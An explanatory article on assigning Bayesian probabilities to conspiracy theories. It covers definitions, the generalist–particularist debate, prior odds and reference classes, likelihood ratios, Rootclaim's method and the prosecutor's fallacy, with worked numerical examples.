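# Assigning Probabilities to Conspiracy Theories

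## Conspiracy theories and degrees of belief

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a group's secret plan. Examples include the theory that the CIA had John F. Kennedy killed and the theory, which turned out to be true, that Richard Nixon's White House hid its links to a burglary. In everyday speech, the phrase often implies that the explanation is foolish. But groups do make secret plans, and their accusers are sometimes right, so calling an explanation a conspiracy theory doesn't settle whether it is true.

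Some people try to judge how seriously to take a conspiracy theory by assigning it a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). They list the rival explanations of the event, estimate how likely each one seemed at first, and then use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to update those estimates for each piece of evidence. Forensic scientists use the same formula to identify human remains. Applying it to conspiracy theories is difficult from the start because scholars disagree about which explanations belong in the category and whether the whole category deserves suspicion. It is also unclear what a probability could mean for something that has already either happened or not.

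### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, collected 107 peer-reviewed publications in English that state and endorse a definition, and coded the features of each definition. The most common feature is intention, meaning that someone acts on purpose, which appears in 84.1% of the definitions. Coalition, meaning that several people act together, appears in 74.8%, and secrecy in 72%. Fewer definitions mention that the conspirators are powerful (41.1%), that they mean harm (36.4%), or that the theory contradicts the official account (17.8%). Nefes and colleagues point out that some of the agreement on the most common features is to be expected, because the word "conspiracy" already implies acting together (the Latin *conspirare* means "to breathe together").

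Watergate is the usual test case for definitions of "conspiracy theory". In June 1972, men working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. Nixon and his aides concealed the White House's part in the affair until the cover-up collapsed, and Nixon resigned in 1974. Several powerful people had acted together, deliberately and in secret, to damage their opponents. The theory that the White House was involved also contradicted the official account for as long as the White House denied everything. In 1972, the theory would therefore have met even a definition that required all six features.

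The definitions it fails are mostly those that make weakness part of what a conspiracy theory is, and few definitions do this. Ten of the 107 (9.3%) define conspiracy theories partly by weak evidence or bad reasoning. Twelve include some negative judgement, such as the one by the psychologists Robert Brotherton and Christopher French that begins "an unverified and relatively implausible allegation of conspiracy". Wikipedia's 2019 entry also reserved the term for cases where other explanations are more probable, which excluded Watergate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* notes.

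Ordinary speakers, like Wikipedia, tend to view conspiracy theories negatively. Reuter (2024), in *Salient semantics*, asked 40 people to name three features characteristic of a conspiracy theory. One gave only examples, and of the other 39, 34 (87%) listed at least one negative feature, such as "far-fetched" or "lies". The sample is small, and a feature that comes quickly to mind need not be part of a word's meaning. For example, people readily mention that sharks attack humans, though hardly any sharks do. So Reuter still treats Watergate as a true and justified conspiracy theory.

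Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, instead proposes that conspiracy theories are allegations of conspiracy that conflict with the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, the people recognised as experts because of their credentials and positions. This fits how people talk about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The accepted account involves a conspiracy by al-Qaeda, but hardly anyone calls it a conspiracy theory. A theory can also lose the label under this definition. The claim that the US National Security Agency was spying on Americans on a large scale may once have been a conspiracy theory, but it stopped being one when the agency's programme came to light.

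The neutral definition is the workable one for assigning probabilities to conspiracy theories. If conspiracy theories were false by definition, a person would have to decide whether a theory was true before knowing whether it was a conspiracy theory, a difficulty that Harris raises. The probability of a "true conspiracy theory" would also be zero whatever the evidence. The neutral definition includes odd cases such as surprise parties, but these do not affect the probability calculations.

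### One at a time or as a class

Philosophers disagree about whether being a conspiracy theory is itself a reason to doubt a theory. Particularists hold that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, so a person may doubt one before looking into its details. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced the two names in 2010, but the disagreement goes back to Karl Popper, who attacked the habit of explaining social events by finding the people who planned them. Popper granted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intends.

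Particularists answer that history is full of conspiracies, and that people who dismiss conspiracy theories out of hand help conspirators. In announcing a panel on the dispute, Clarke, Dentith and Pigden (2026) describe particularism as the dominant view among philosophers. Harris suspects that published work overstates its dominance, because philosophers who find generalism obvious may see no need to defend it in print.

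Harris's published argument for generalism distinguishes two kinds of particularism. Harris accepts weak particularism, the thesis that the right verdict on a theory depends on the evidence for and against it. Strong particularism adds that no evidence counts against conspiracy theories as a class, and Harris rejects it because their track record is such evidence. People produce these theories in enormous numbers and about almost anything. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, theories soon linked it to Hillary Clinton. Followers of the QAnon movement proposed that Joe Biden had been secretly allied with Donald Trump, and also that a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods had taken Biden's place. Many theories of the same event contradict one another, so most of them must be false even if nobody can tell which. A person who knows only that something is a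 conspiracy theory should therefore give it a low probability, and may raise it when good evidence turns up.

It is unclear how low the proportion of true conspiracy theories is. Nobody can count all the theories there have been, and Harris admits that no precise proportion is available. The proportion also depends on what counts as a conspiracy theory. Harris leaves out allegations that the experts accept, which removes many of the theories that proved true. Under the broad definition that many particularists prefer, the al-Qaeda plot counts as a true conspiracy theory, along with every coup and price-fixing ring that historians accept.

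Because of this dependence, some philosophers think the dispute is empty. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, argue that either side can win just by choosing its definition. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory". They try to make the dispute a real one by analysing the ordinary concept, and their resulting definition implies generalism. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply to Boudry and Napolitano that particularists argue for their definition rather than simply stipulate it. The argument is that anyone who wants to find out what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories cannot start by assuming that something is.

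The newest particularist objection is that Harris's claim is too modest. Dentith and Pigden (2026) argue that a doubt which evidence can remove is too weak to justify dismissing anything. They write of the generalist accounts that "true versions are not telling, and telling versions are not true." Whether this criticism is fair depends on how strong the initial doubt is and how much evidence it takes to remove it, both of which are quantities.

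### What a probability means for a past event

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can explain the number as a frequency, since it should rain on about seven in ten of the days given that forecast. Kennedy's assassination happened only once, so there is no series of such cases in which to count how often a plot was responsible. On the view that probability is just long-run frequency, "a 5% probability that the CIA did it" has no meaning.

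A conspiracy theory does have a probability if a probability is a degree of belief, meaning a person's confidence that a claim is true. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart-transplant patient, to whom the surgeon gave a 70% chance of survival. There were no earlier operations from which to take a frequency, but the surgeon could still be fairly confident. On this view, past events are no harder to assign probabilities to than future ones, because a person can be as unsure of what happened as of what will happen. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter lists both tomorrow's weather and the identity of our ancient ancestors among the things people are uncertain about. *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) quotes Spiegelhalter's view that a numerical probability is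 something people construct from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, not a property of the world.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined your degree of belief in a claim as the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Under this definition, some combinations of beliefs guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.5 that Kennedy's killer acted alone, 0.4 that the CIA alone plotted the killing and 0.3 that the Mafia alone did. The three bets together cost 1.20 but pay back at most 1, because at most one of the explanations can be true. A person whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, which philosophers call probabilistic coherence, cannot face a guaranteed loss of this kind.

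Coherence is a weak requirement, though, since someone who gives 0.99 to the CIA plot and 0.01 to everything else satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a more demanding view, on which there may be a fact about how strongly the available evidence in a crime investigation supports each suspect's guilt, whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends such evidential probabilities but declines to say how to measure them, and others doubt that they exist. If they do exist, then when two people look at the same evidence and report 5% and 60%, at least one of them is mistaken; otherwise, both may be beyond criticism.

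Defining degrees of belief by betting is also awkward for conspiracy theories, because somebody has to declare who won the bet. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. This preserves the definition, but the person no longer risks losing anything by naming a price.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a degree of belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare two explanations. Odds of 1 to 99 on a conspiracy against an accident mean that the accident is 99 times as probable. Budowle, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, describe the rule as forensic scientists use it:

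posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence at hand, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a conspiracy C given evidence E is P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E), where P(E|C) is the probability of the evidence if there was a conspiracy. The same expression holds for the rival explanation R. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

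P(C|E) / P(R|E) = [P(C) / P(R)] × [P(E|C) / P(E|R)].

Suppose an official dies in a fall down a staircase, and the only possible explanations are an accident and a murder plot. Let the prior odds of a plot be 1 to 99, though how to choose that figure is a separate problem. It then emerges that the camera on the stairs was not recording that night. If this would happen half the time if there were a plot and one time in twenty if the death were an accident, it is ten times as likely under a plot. The odds of a plot become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

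The figure is lower than many people expect because accidents are so much more common than murders. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 deaths like this one are murders and the rest are accidents. The camera is off in 50 of the murders and in 495 of the 9,900 accidents, so only 50 of the 545 deaths with the camera off are murders.

Suppose the official's diary is also missing, and that this too is ten times as likely if there was a plot. If the two facts are independent, meaning that under either explanation one does not make the other more likely, the odds of a plot become 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%. If the same careless caretaker was in charge of both the camera and the diary, the missing diary would raise the odds much less.

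These figures bear on the dispute between generalists and particularists. A generalist like Harris holds that being a conspiracy theory lowers a theory's prior odds, while its particular merits enter through the likelihood ratios. Particularists want theories judged by the likelihood ratios alone. If being a conspiracy theory justifies prior odds of 1 to 99, two good pieces of evidence bring a theory to about even odds, and particularists such as Dentith and Pigden have a point. If it justifies odds of one in a million, reaching even odds takes six such pieces, and a busy person could reasonably ignore most conspiracy theories. Harris's argument gives no figure for the prior odds, so it does not settle the dispute.

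A degree of belief also differs from a decision to accept a theory. *Betting on Conspiracy* (Tsapos 2024) presents a model by Gabriel Doyle in which the evidence is nine times likelier under the ordinary explanation than under the conspiracy. The model also subtracts a fixed penalty from the ordinary explanation to represent motives other than accuracy, such as the satisfaction of holding a belief. A person who initially gives the conspiracy a 5% probability rejects it, while a person who starts at 20% accepts it. Without the penalty, the evidence would lower the second person's odds on the conspiracy from 1:4 to 1:36, so this person accepts a theory that has a probability under 3% by their own figures.

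Scientists have used the rule in real research on a single past fact. In *Identification of the remains of King Richard III*, King, Gonzalez Fortes and colleagues (2014) asked whether a skeleton from the site of a Leicester friary was that of Richard, who died in battle in 1485. Its mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, matched that of a living relative in the female line. Its Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, did not match those of the male-line relatives. The skeleton could still be Richard's if a recorded father in the family tree was not the biological one, and the geneticists put the chance of this at 16% over the 19 generations in question. The genetic evidence as a whole had a likelihood ratio of 79. This raises a sceptical prior probability of 0.025 (odds of 1 to 39) to about two thirds, and a prior of 0.5 to almost 99%. The remaining evidence, which included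 the skeleton's age, battle wounds and curved spine, had a ratio of 85,000. The product of the two ratios is 6.7 million, which raises either prior to above 0.99999.

King and colleagues kept their hypothesis despite the unmatched Y chromosome by allowing for an undocumented father, but the mismatch still weakened their case. Without the Y-chromosome result, the genetic ratio would have been 478, about six times higher. They could calculate this effect because other studies had estimated how often the recorded father is the wrong one. A believer in a conspiracy who explains a missing document as shredded and a contrary one as forged seldom has any such rate to consult, and Harris observes that most false conspiracy theories fit the evidence because of explanations like these. For some events, no confession, archive or trial will ever establish what happened, so nobody can check the probability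 against the truth as one checks a forecast against the next day's weather. Does the procedure still work when a theory can explain everything, or when no outcome will ever settle it?

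## Choosing the rival explanations and their starting odds

The calculation about the official who fell down the stairs included only two explanations, an accident and a murder plot, and started with odds of 1 to 99. Both choices were arbitrary, and changing either one can change the answer as much as strong evidence can.

### A list that covers everything once

The explanations must exclude one another, or the same possibility will count twice. "Murder" and "plot" overlap because a murder can result from a plot. "Accident" and "cover-up" overlap too, since the official might have slipped on a loose carpet and the ministry might then have destroyed the maintenance records to escape blame. In that case there was a conspiracy, but it didn't cause the death. Dentith (2016) points out in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* that someone who shows that a conspiracy existed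 still has to show that it caused the event. The list should therefore answer a single question, such as what made the official fall.

The list must also cover every possibility, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If an explanation is missing, its share goes to the others. Suppose the police find that someone broke a ground-floor window from outside that night. If this happens by coincidence on one night in 1,000, and in one plot in 100 because careful plotters seldom break windows, then it is ten times as likely under a plot. Like the camera that wasn't recording, the broken window raises the odds of a plot to 10 to 99, or about 9%.

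But neither explanation makes the broken window likely, which suggests that the list is too short. We can add a third entry, "something else", with a prior probability of 1%, and reduce the accident's prior to 98%. Suppose the chance of a broken window under "something else" is 1 in 10. Multiplying each prior by the chance of a broken window under that explanation gives 0.00098 for the accident, 0.0001 for the plot and 0.001 for something else. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 47%, 5% and 48%. The new entry would include a killing without a plot, such as a burglar panicking and pushing the official.

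Such an entry is called a catch-all. Adding it barely changed the odds of a plot against an accident, now 10 to 98, but it halved the probability of a plot. We can therefore compare two explanations by their odds without a catch-all, but we need one to turn those odds into a probability. The 1 in 10 was a guess, because nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of. The catch-all still keeps people from treating a failure of the official account as proof of one particular plot.

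People leave explanations out for ordinary reasons. Dentith mentions that they may lack knowledge, tend to ignore certain possibilities, or depend on what others have told them. Gabriel Doyle, whose model Tsapos discusses, thinks some people accept a conspiracy theory because they never considered the true, ordinary explanation. People can also fail to consider a conspiracy.

### Splitting and lumping

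The way the list divides the plots also affects the numbers. One theory about the 1986 assassination of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme is that the country's security service, Säpo, arranged it with the CIA. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 6% to Säpo's involvement, 5% to the CIA's, and 4% to the involvement of both. The probability that at least one of them took part is 6 + 5 − 4 = 7%, not 11%, because the 6% and the 5% both include the joint plot. Listing Säpo alone (2%), the CIA alone (1%) and the two together (4%) avoids counting the joint plot twice.

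Splitting "conspiracy" into separate plots can make a likely conspiracy look unlikely. If a lone gunman has a probability of 40% and each of six plots has 10%, the lone gunman is the most probable single explanation, but the probability that there was a plot is 60%. A believer in one of the six plots makes the opposite mistake by claiming the whole 60% for it. The starting probabilities also can't come from giving each explanation on the list an equal share. Equal shares for "lone gunman" and "plot" give the plot one half, but replacing "plot" with "Säpo plot" and "CIA plot" raises the total for plots to two thirds without any new evidence.

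Sometimes every serious explanation involves a conspiracy. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer and a critic of Vladimir Putin, died in London in 2006 after drinking tea poisoned with polonium-210, which is rare and very expensive. Dentith considers two theories: that the Russian state had Litvinenko killed, and that Russian dissidents did it to make Putin look guilty. Both explain who gave him the poison and where it came from, so the evidence about the poisoning raises the probability of a conspiracy almost to 1 but does little to change the odds between the two theories. Sir Robert Owen, the judge who chaired the public inquiry, concluded that people in the Russian security service had ordered the killing, probably with Putin's approval.

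### Reference classes

Prior odds usually come from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that can be used to count how often each explanation was right. The class has to match the kind of event. Boudry (2022), a critic of conspiracy theories, accepts in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* that most putsches, political assassinations and terrorist attacks in the historical record were conspiracies. Dentith, a defender of such theories, would look for a conspiracy behind a political scandal but not behind extreme weather.

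A single case belongs to many classes. The official's death from a fall on the stairs is also the death of a witness if the official was due to testify in court the following week. Suppose that plots cause 1 in 10,000 deaths from falls and 1 in 20 deaths of witnesses about to testify. Investigators then find evidence that is 100 times as likely under a plot as under any other explanation. A starting probability of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19, which the evidence raises to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. A starting probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, which the evidence raises to 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

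The same evidence thus nearly convinces one person and leaves another unmoved. In Dentith's example, a little evidence justifies suspecting a partner of cheating if 99% of people cheat, but it takes a lot if 99% are faithful.

The two starting points for the official's death need not conflict. One person can start from falls in general and count the upcoming testimony as evidence, while another starts from the deaths of witnesses and leaves the testimony out. They will agree if the testimony is about 526 times as likely when there was a plot as when there wasn't, because that raises the first person's odds of 1 to 9,999 to the second's 1 to 19. Anyone who starts from the deaths of witnesses and then cites the testimony as evidence counts it twice.

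A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. There may be only two officials on record who died on the stairs in the week before they were to testify, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### The dispute over the base rate

The base rate is how often claims of a given kind are true, regardless of the details of any particular case. Harris judges it low for conspiracy theories because their general record is poor. This follows an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that present scientific theories are probably false because most past ones were. Defenders of science reply that theories get closer to the truth over time, but Harris sees no reason to think that conspiracy theories do. A long list of vindicated theories proves little if the list of false ones is vastly longer, because the base rate depends on the proportion that are true.

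Harris's low probability is only a starting point, before anyone looks at a theory's details. This answers the objection that absurd theories shouldn't discredit sensible ones.

That leaves open how low the starting probability should be. Pfeifer (2023), in *Towards a conceptual framework for conspiracy theory theories*, suggests that people who call conspiracy theories false often mean that most or almost all of them are, and reads "most" as a proportion above some threshold over one half. But "most are false" can be true whether one theory in three is right or one in 10,000. Counting them would require a rule for what counts as a separate theory, which Harris admits is lacking. Suppose ten theories have proved true, and people have proposed 1,000 false variants belonging to 50 families. The share of true theories is about 1% if each false variant counts separately and 17% if each family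 counts as one theory.

Dentith replies that people set the starting odds too low, partly because they define conspiracy theories in a way that excludes real conspiracies. The philosopher Pete Mandik, for example, doesn't count accounts of Watergate as proper conspiracy theories because the plot did not stay secret. On that definition, a theory stops being a conspiracy theory once good evidence exposes the plot. Dentith's own examples include Volkswagen, which used cheating devices to get its diesel cars through emissions tests while senior staff blamed the testers, and the historian Kathryn Olmsted's account of a century of secret dealing by US governments. These cases show that conspiracies are common in some areas of life, but not what proportion of conspiracy theories are true. Dentith concedes that how likely conspiracies are is an empirical question, and that nobody knows the answer.

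Part of the undercount comes from relabelling. Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win* (2024) describes a study of how some speculative conspiracy theories gain official status while others are rejected. If the accepted theories then lose the label, as they do under Harris's definition, a survey of what people now call conspiracy theories will miss them. If 10 of 100 theories have proved true, the survey will find only the other 90, none of them true. A fair count has to include every theory that ever had the label.

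No counting rule can account for conspiracies that stay secret. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that has never come out, however many there are. If historians know of 100 conspiracies, the true total might be 110 or 10,000. Boudry also concedes that the known cases are a biased sample, though he thinks large plots leave too many traces to stay hidden easily.

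Hidden plots affect Harris's argument less than they seem to, because a plot that nobody suspected never gave rise to a theory. They matter only where somebody proposed the right theory and it was recorded as false. We don't know how often this has happened, and not knowing doesn't favor a high estimate over a low one. However well plots are hidden, theories that contradict one another can't all be true, so ten incompatible theories about one event have an average probability of at most 10%.

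Dentith's examples also concern how often people conspire, while Harris's record concerns how often accusations of conspiracy are right. The starting odds for the death on the stairs should reflect how often plots cause such deaths, and the accusation should then be treated as evidence. If people allege a plot after almost every official's death, the allegation is about as likely without a plot as with one, so it hardly changes the odds. Plots can therefore be fairly common among such deaths even if accusations are a poor guide to them.

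Harris's definition requires that experts reject the theory. Their rejection is also evidence against it, and its weight depends on how reliable the experts are. Particularists point to the Soviet Union, where contradicting the authorities hardly counted against a claim. Harris replies that we know about Soviet falsehoods largely through other experts, and that unreliable authorities elsewhere don't make our own unreliable. This is a fair reply for countries with independent courts, universities and newspapers, but because experts are not equally reliable everywhere, the same starting odds can't be used for every country and period.

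### Judging belief without agreed odds

If nobody knows the base rate, it's unclear what would make belief in a conspiracy theory irrational. Tsapos (2025), in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Neil Levy. Objectively rational people use the procedure most likely to reach the truth, while subjectively rational people use the one that is best by their own standards. Someone who consults tea leaves may therefore be subjectively rational but objectively very irrational.

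In the earlier *Betting on Conspiracy*, Tsapos compares three strategies for separating rational from irrational belief. The objectivist strategy derives a conspiracy's real probability from facts such as the number of people involved. Its main example is David Robert Grimes's model of how long secrets last, with a leak rate based on three exposed conspiracies. Tsapos objects that such a model estimates how quickly a plot fails if it will eventually be exposed, so it may greatly overstate the risk of exposure for plots in general. A representative sample would solve the problem, but it would have to include plots that nobody has discovered.

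A second strategy is to start from the believer's own probabilities, as Doyle's model does, and check whether the person reasons correctly from them. This can explain why two reasonable people disagree, but Tsapos doubts that people have such definite probabilities.

Tsapos therefore develops a third strategy that uses no probabilities, only the value a person places on each outcome. An amateur investigator of the Palme murder would rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as being the first to solve it, rejecting a false theory, being duped by real conspirators, and looking like a crank. Someone who aims for the best outcome will believe the theory, while someone who tries to avoid the worst will not.

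Another rule is to minimise one's greatest regret, meaning the gap between what one got and the best one could have had. Tsapos gives solving the case a value of 50, rightly rejecting a false theory 10, being duped −2 and looking like a crank −10. The greatest regret is 20 for a believer and 52 for a doubter, so the rule favours belief. If solving the case were worth only 15, the doubter's greatest regret would fall to 17 and the rule would favour doubt, even though the evidence about who shot Palme would be the same. The rule can help explain why people commit themselves to a theory, which is mainly how Tsapos intends it, but it can't supply starting odds.

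### Intervals in place of single numbers

Pfeifer keeps probabilities but allows them to be intervals. Someone who can't defend a single figure might put the probability of a plot between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts the probability of no plot between 0.9 and 0.99. Exact figures can also lead to an interval. Suppose the probability that a group met secretly is 0.7, and the probability that it ordered a killing, if it met, is 0.8. The probability that it met and ordered the killing is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. There is also a 0.3 probability that the group didn't meet, and nothing has been assumed about how likely it was to order the killing in that case, so this could add anything from 0 to 0.3. The probability that the group ordered the killing is therefore between 0.56 and 0.86.

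An interval from 0 to 1 means that a person knows nothing about the probability, whereas 0.5 means that they think the claim is exactly as likely as not. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises every starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, but some are so small that they remain close to 0. The updated interval therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and the same is true for any finite likelihood ratio. A person has to rule out some starting probabilities before such evidence can narrow the interval.

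Reference classes can supply the limits of the interval. In the staircase example, a person who can't choose between the two classes might start with an interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. Evidence with a ratio of 100 turns this into an interval from about 1% to 84%, so the answer still depends heavily on the choice of class. Evidence as strong as that for Richard III's skeleton, with a ratio of 6.7 million, would raise even the lower end above 99.8%.

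## Turning evidence into likelihood ratios

The ratio of 10 for the camera on the stairs was made up. Anyone who investigates a real event has to estimate such a ratio for every fact that bears on it, often without statistics, and then multiply the ratios together. The fullest public attempt to do this is Rootclaim, a website that the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded and pays for. According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Wilf has worked on the method since 2016 and will bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, an offer that led to a debate about the origins of COVID-19. Rootclaim is now teaching the method to AI models and probably won't publish new analyses in the meantime.

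### Rootclaim's procedure

The procedure in Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation* begins with a list of mutually exclusive explanations that cover every reasonable possibility. Rootclaim drops explanations it finds highly implausible. If the list still can't be complete, Rootclaim treats it as complete so that the mathematics works. Because there is no catch-all for unlisted explanations, the listed ones together get slightly too much probability.

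Rootclaim then gives each explanation a starting probability based on general statistics and similar past cases. If an explanation needs an added assumption, Rootclaim multiplies the starting probability by the assumption's probability. In its example, two explanations start at 90% and 10%, and the first needs an assumption that is 40% likely. The 90% becomes 36%, and rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% gives 78% and 22%.

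Rootclaim then estimates how likely the evidence would be under each explanation, as in the staircase example. It groups facts that share a cause and gives each group one factor under each explanation.

Rootclaim allows for error in two ways. It avoids extreme factors, since the reasoning behind them may be wrong, and it rates each source's reliability, defined as one minus the probability that the source would make the report if the report were false. A source rated 95% has a one-in-twenty chance of making a false report, so its report can't raise the odds by more than a factor of 20. The rating also reflects motives, so a source with a huge benefit from lying and little to lose if caught gets a 1% chance of telling the truth. A guilty suspect is more likely than an innocent one to invent an alibi, so Rootclaim enters the alibi as "Mr. X said he was at home" and asks how likely that statement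 is under each explanation.

### Does Putin have cancer?

Rootclaim's *Does Putin Have Cancer?* (2022) applies the method to rumours about the Russian president's health. The rumours imply a conspiracy, because officials and doctors would have had to hide the illness. Rootclaim considers three explanations: Putin had thyroid cancer in the past ten years, he had some other cancer, or he had none. It counts an undiagnosed cancer as none.

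Among Russian men in their sixties, 14.32% develop a cancer other than thyroid cancer. Rootclaim lowered this to 10% because Putin's habits are healthier than average. For thyroid cancer, it gives a population figure of 0.08% and a starting figure of 0.8%, so one may be a misprint. Rootclaim then considered five groups of evidence. In the table, the ratio compares the probability of the evidence under "other cancer" with its probability under "no cancer", and the other columns show the running result.

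| Evidence | Ratio | Other cancer | Thyroid cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10% | 0.8% | 89% |
| Strict COVID-19 precautions | 1.1 | 11% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Pattern of disappearances from public view | 0.25 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Doctors' visits | 1.6 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Swollen face | 5.6 | 22% | 0.4% | 77% |
| No visible hair loss | 0.56 | 13% | 0.5% | 86% |

Some of these facts are weaker evidence than they seem. Steroids given with chemotherapy can make a face swell, but Putin could have been taking steroids for more likely reasons. Proekt, an independent Russian news outlet, reported that cancer and thyroid specialists had stayed in Sochi when Putin was there. Rootclaim could confirm fewer than half of the days and thought Proekt had probably picked the visits that fitted its story.

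The five ratios multiply to about 1.4, so the evidence only lowered the probability of "no cancer" from 89% to 86%. The individual ratios still mattered, since "no cancer" would have ended at about 61% without the disappearances and about 97% without the swollen face. Rootclaim concedes that the ratios are guesses where no study of similar cases exists. Guessing is unavoidable, but several common errors would spoil the result even if the guesses were good.

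### Leaving out the rival explanation

In 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden unexplained deaths of babies) in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million. This is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The jury needed to compare it with the probability of a mother murdering two of her babies, which is also extremely low. If that happened in 1 family in 730 million, for example, two cot deaths would be ten times as probable as two murders. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

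Taking 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Older advice told experts to avoid this by stating the probability of guilt directly, which requires prior odds. *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that experts who report only a likelihood ratio have had little guidance on avoiding the fallacy.

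Even a correct ratio can mislead. With the figures above, someone could start from odds of 1 to 730 million that a mother murders two babies and treat the deaths as the evidence. The deaths are certain if she murdered them and have a 1-in-73-million chance otherwise, so the ratio is 73 million in favour of guilt. The posterior odds of guilt are only 1 to 10, though the ratio sounds overwhelming. Someone else could put both rarities into the prior odds, making them 1 to 10, and give the deaths a ratio of 1 because either explanation guarantees them. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, suggest based on two case studies that people make fewer mistakes with the second method.

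Both halves of a ratio must also describe the same fact. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* gives the example of a burglary with two suspects. It would be wrong to compare the probability that one drives a car with the probability that the other drives a blue Toyota. If 90% of people drive a car and 1% drive a blue Toyota, this produces a factor of 90 against the first suspect with no evidence to support it. It would be the same mistake, in the case of the official's death, to compare the chance that a plot would leave something odd behind with the chance that an accident would happen while this particular camera was off.

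According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, estimating a sensible likelihood ratio requires understanding what the world would be like if each explanation were true. This is hard for someone who has spent months thinking about a conspiracy and only a few minutes considering that the event was an accident.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The probability of two pieces of evidence under an explanation H is

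P(E1, E2|H) = P(E1|H) × P(E2|E1, H).

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given H and the first piece. It equals P(E2|H) only if the two pieces are independent given H.

Suppose two newspapers report that a stranger entered the building on the night the official fell. Each paper would print this 60% of the time if there was a plot and 6% of the time if there was an accident, a ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, the two ratios multiply to 100, which raises prior odds of 1 to 99 to about even. But if both reports trace back to one anonymous source, and the second paper would copy the first 90% of the time whether or not there was a plot, the second ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the probability of a plot is only 9%. If the second paper did some checking, and would copy the story only 45% of the time if there was no plot, its ratio would be 2 and the probability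 of a plot would be 17%.

Rootclaim puts its evidence groups in order and judges each one given those before it. In one example, a suspect was seen at a place where the police then found the murder weapon with the suspect's fingerprints on it. If a guilty suspect is 20 times as likely to have been there, and the culprit is 10 times as likely as others who were there to have touched the weapon, the combined likelihood ratio is 200. The fingerprints alone also have a ratio of 200, because nobody could have left them without being there. Multiplying 20 by 200 would therefore count the suspect's presence twice.

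Dependence can also make evidence stronger. The official's diary would be missing 50% of the time if there was a plot and 5% of the time if there was an accident, a ratio of 10. If plotters careful enough to switch off the camera would take the diary 80% of the time, the diary's ratio, given the camera, is 16. The two facts together raise the odds of a plot to 160 to 99, or about 62%.

### The chance that the model is wrong

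Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and the chance that an innocent person would match is one in a billion. The likelihood ratio looks like a billion. Wilf, in an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, objects that coincidence isn't the only way for an innocent person to match. The laboratory may have made a mistake, for example, or someone may have framed the suspect. If M means that the statistical model describes the case correctly, the probability of the evidence under the rival explanation R is

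P(E|R) = P(M|R) × P(E|R, M) + P(not M|R) × P(E|R, not M).

If laboratories err once in 1,000 cases and every error produces a match, an innocent suspect's chance of matching is 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 1, or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. If a guilty suspect is sure to match, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000. Testing enough DNA markers to reduce the chance of a coincidental match to one in a trillion would still leave the ratio at about 1,000. A second match, from a laboratory that tested fresh samples and made its errors independently, would raise it to about a million.

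If the culprit could be any of a million people and nothing else points to the suspect, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 999,999. A likelihood ratio of a billion raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1, but a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to about 1 to 1,000.

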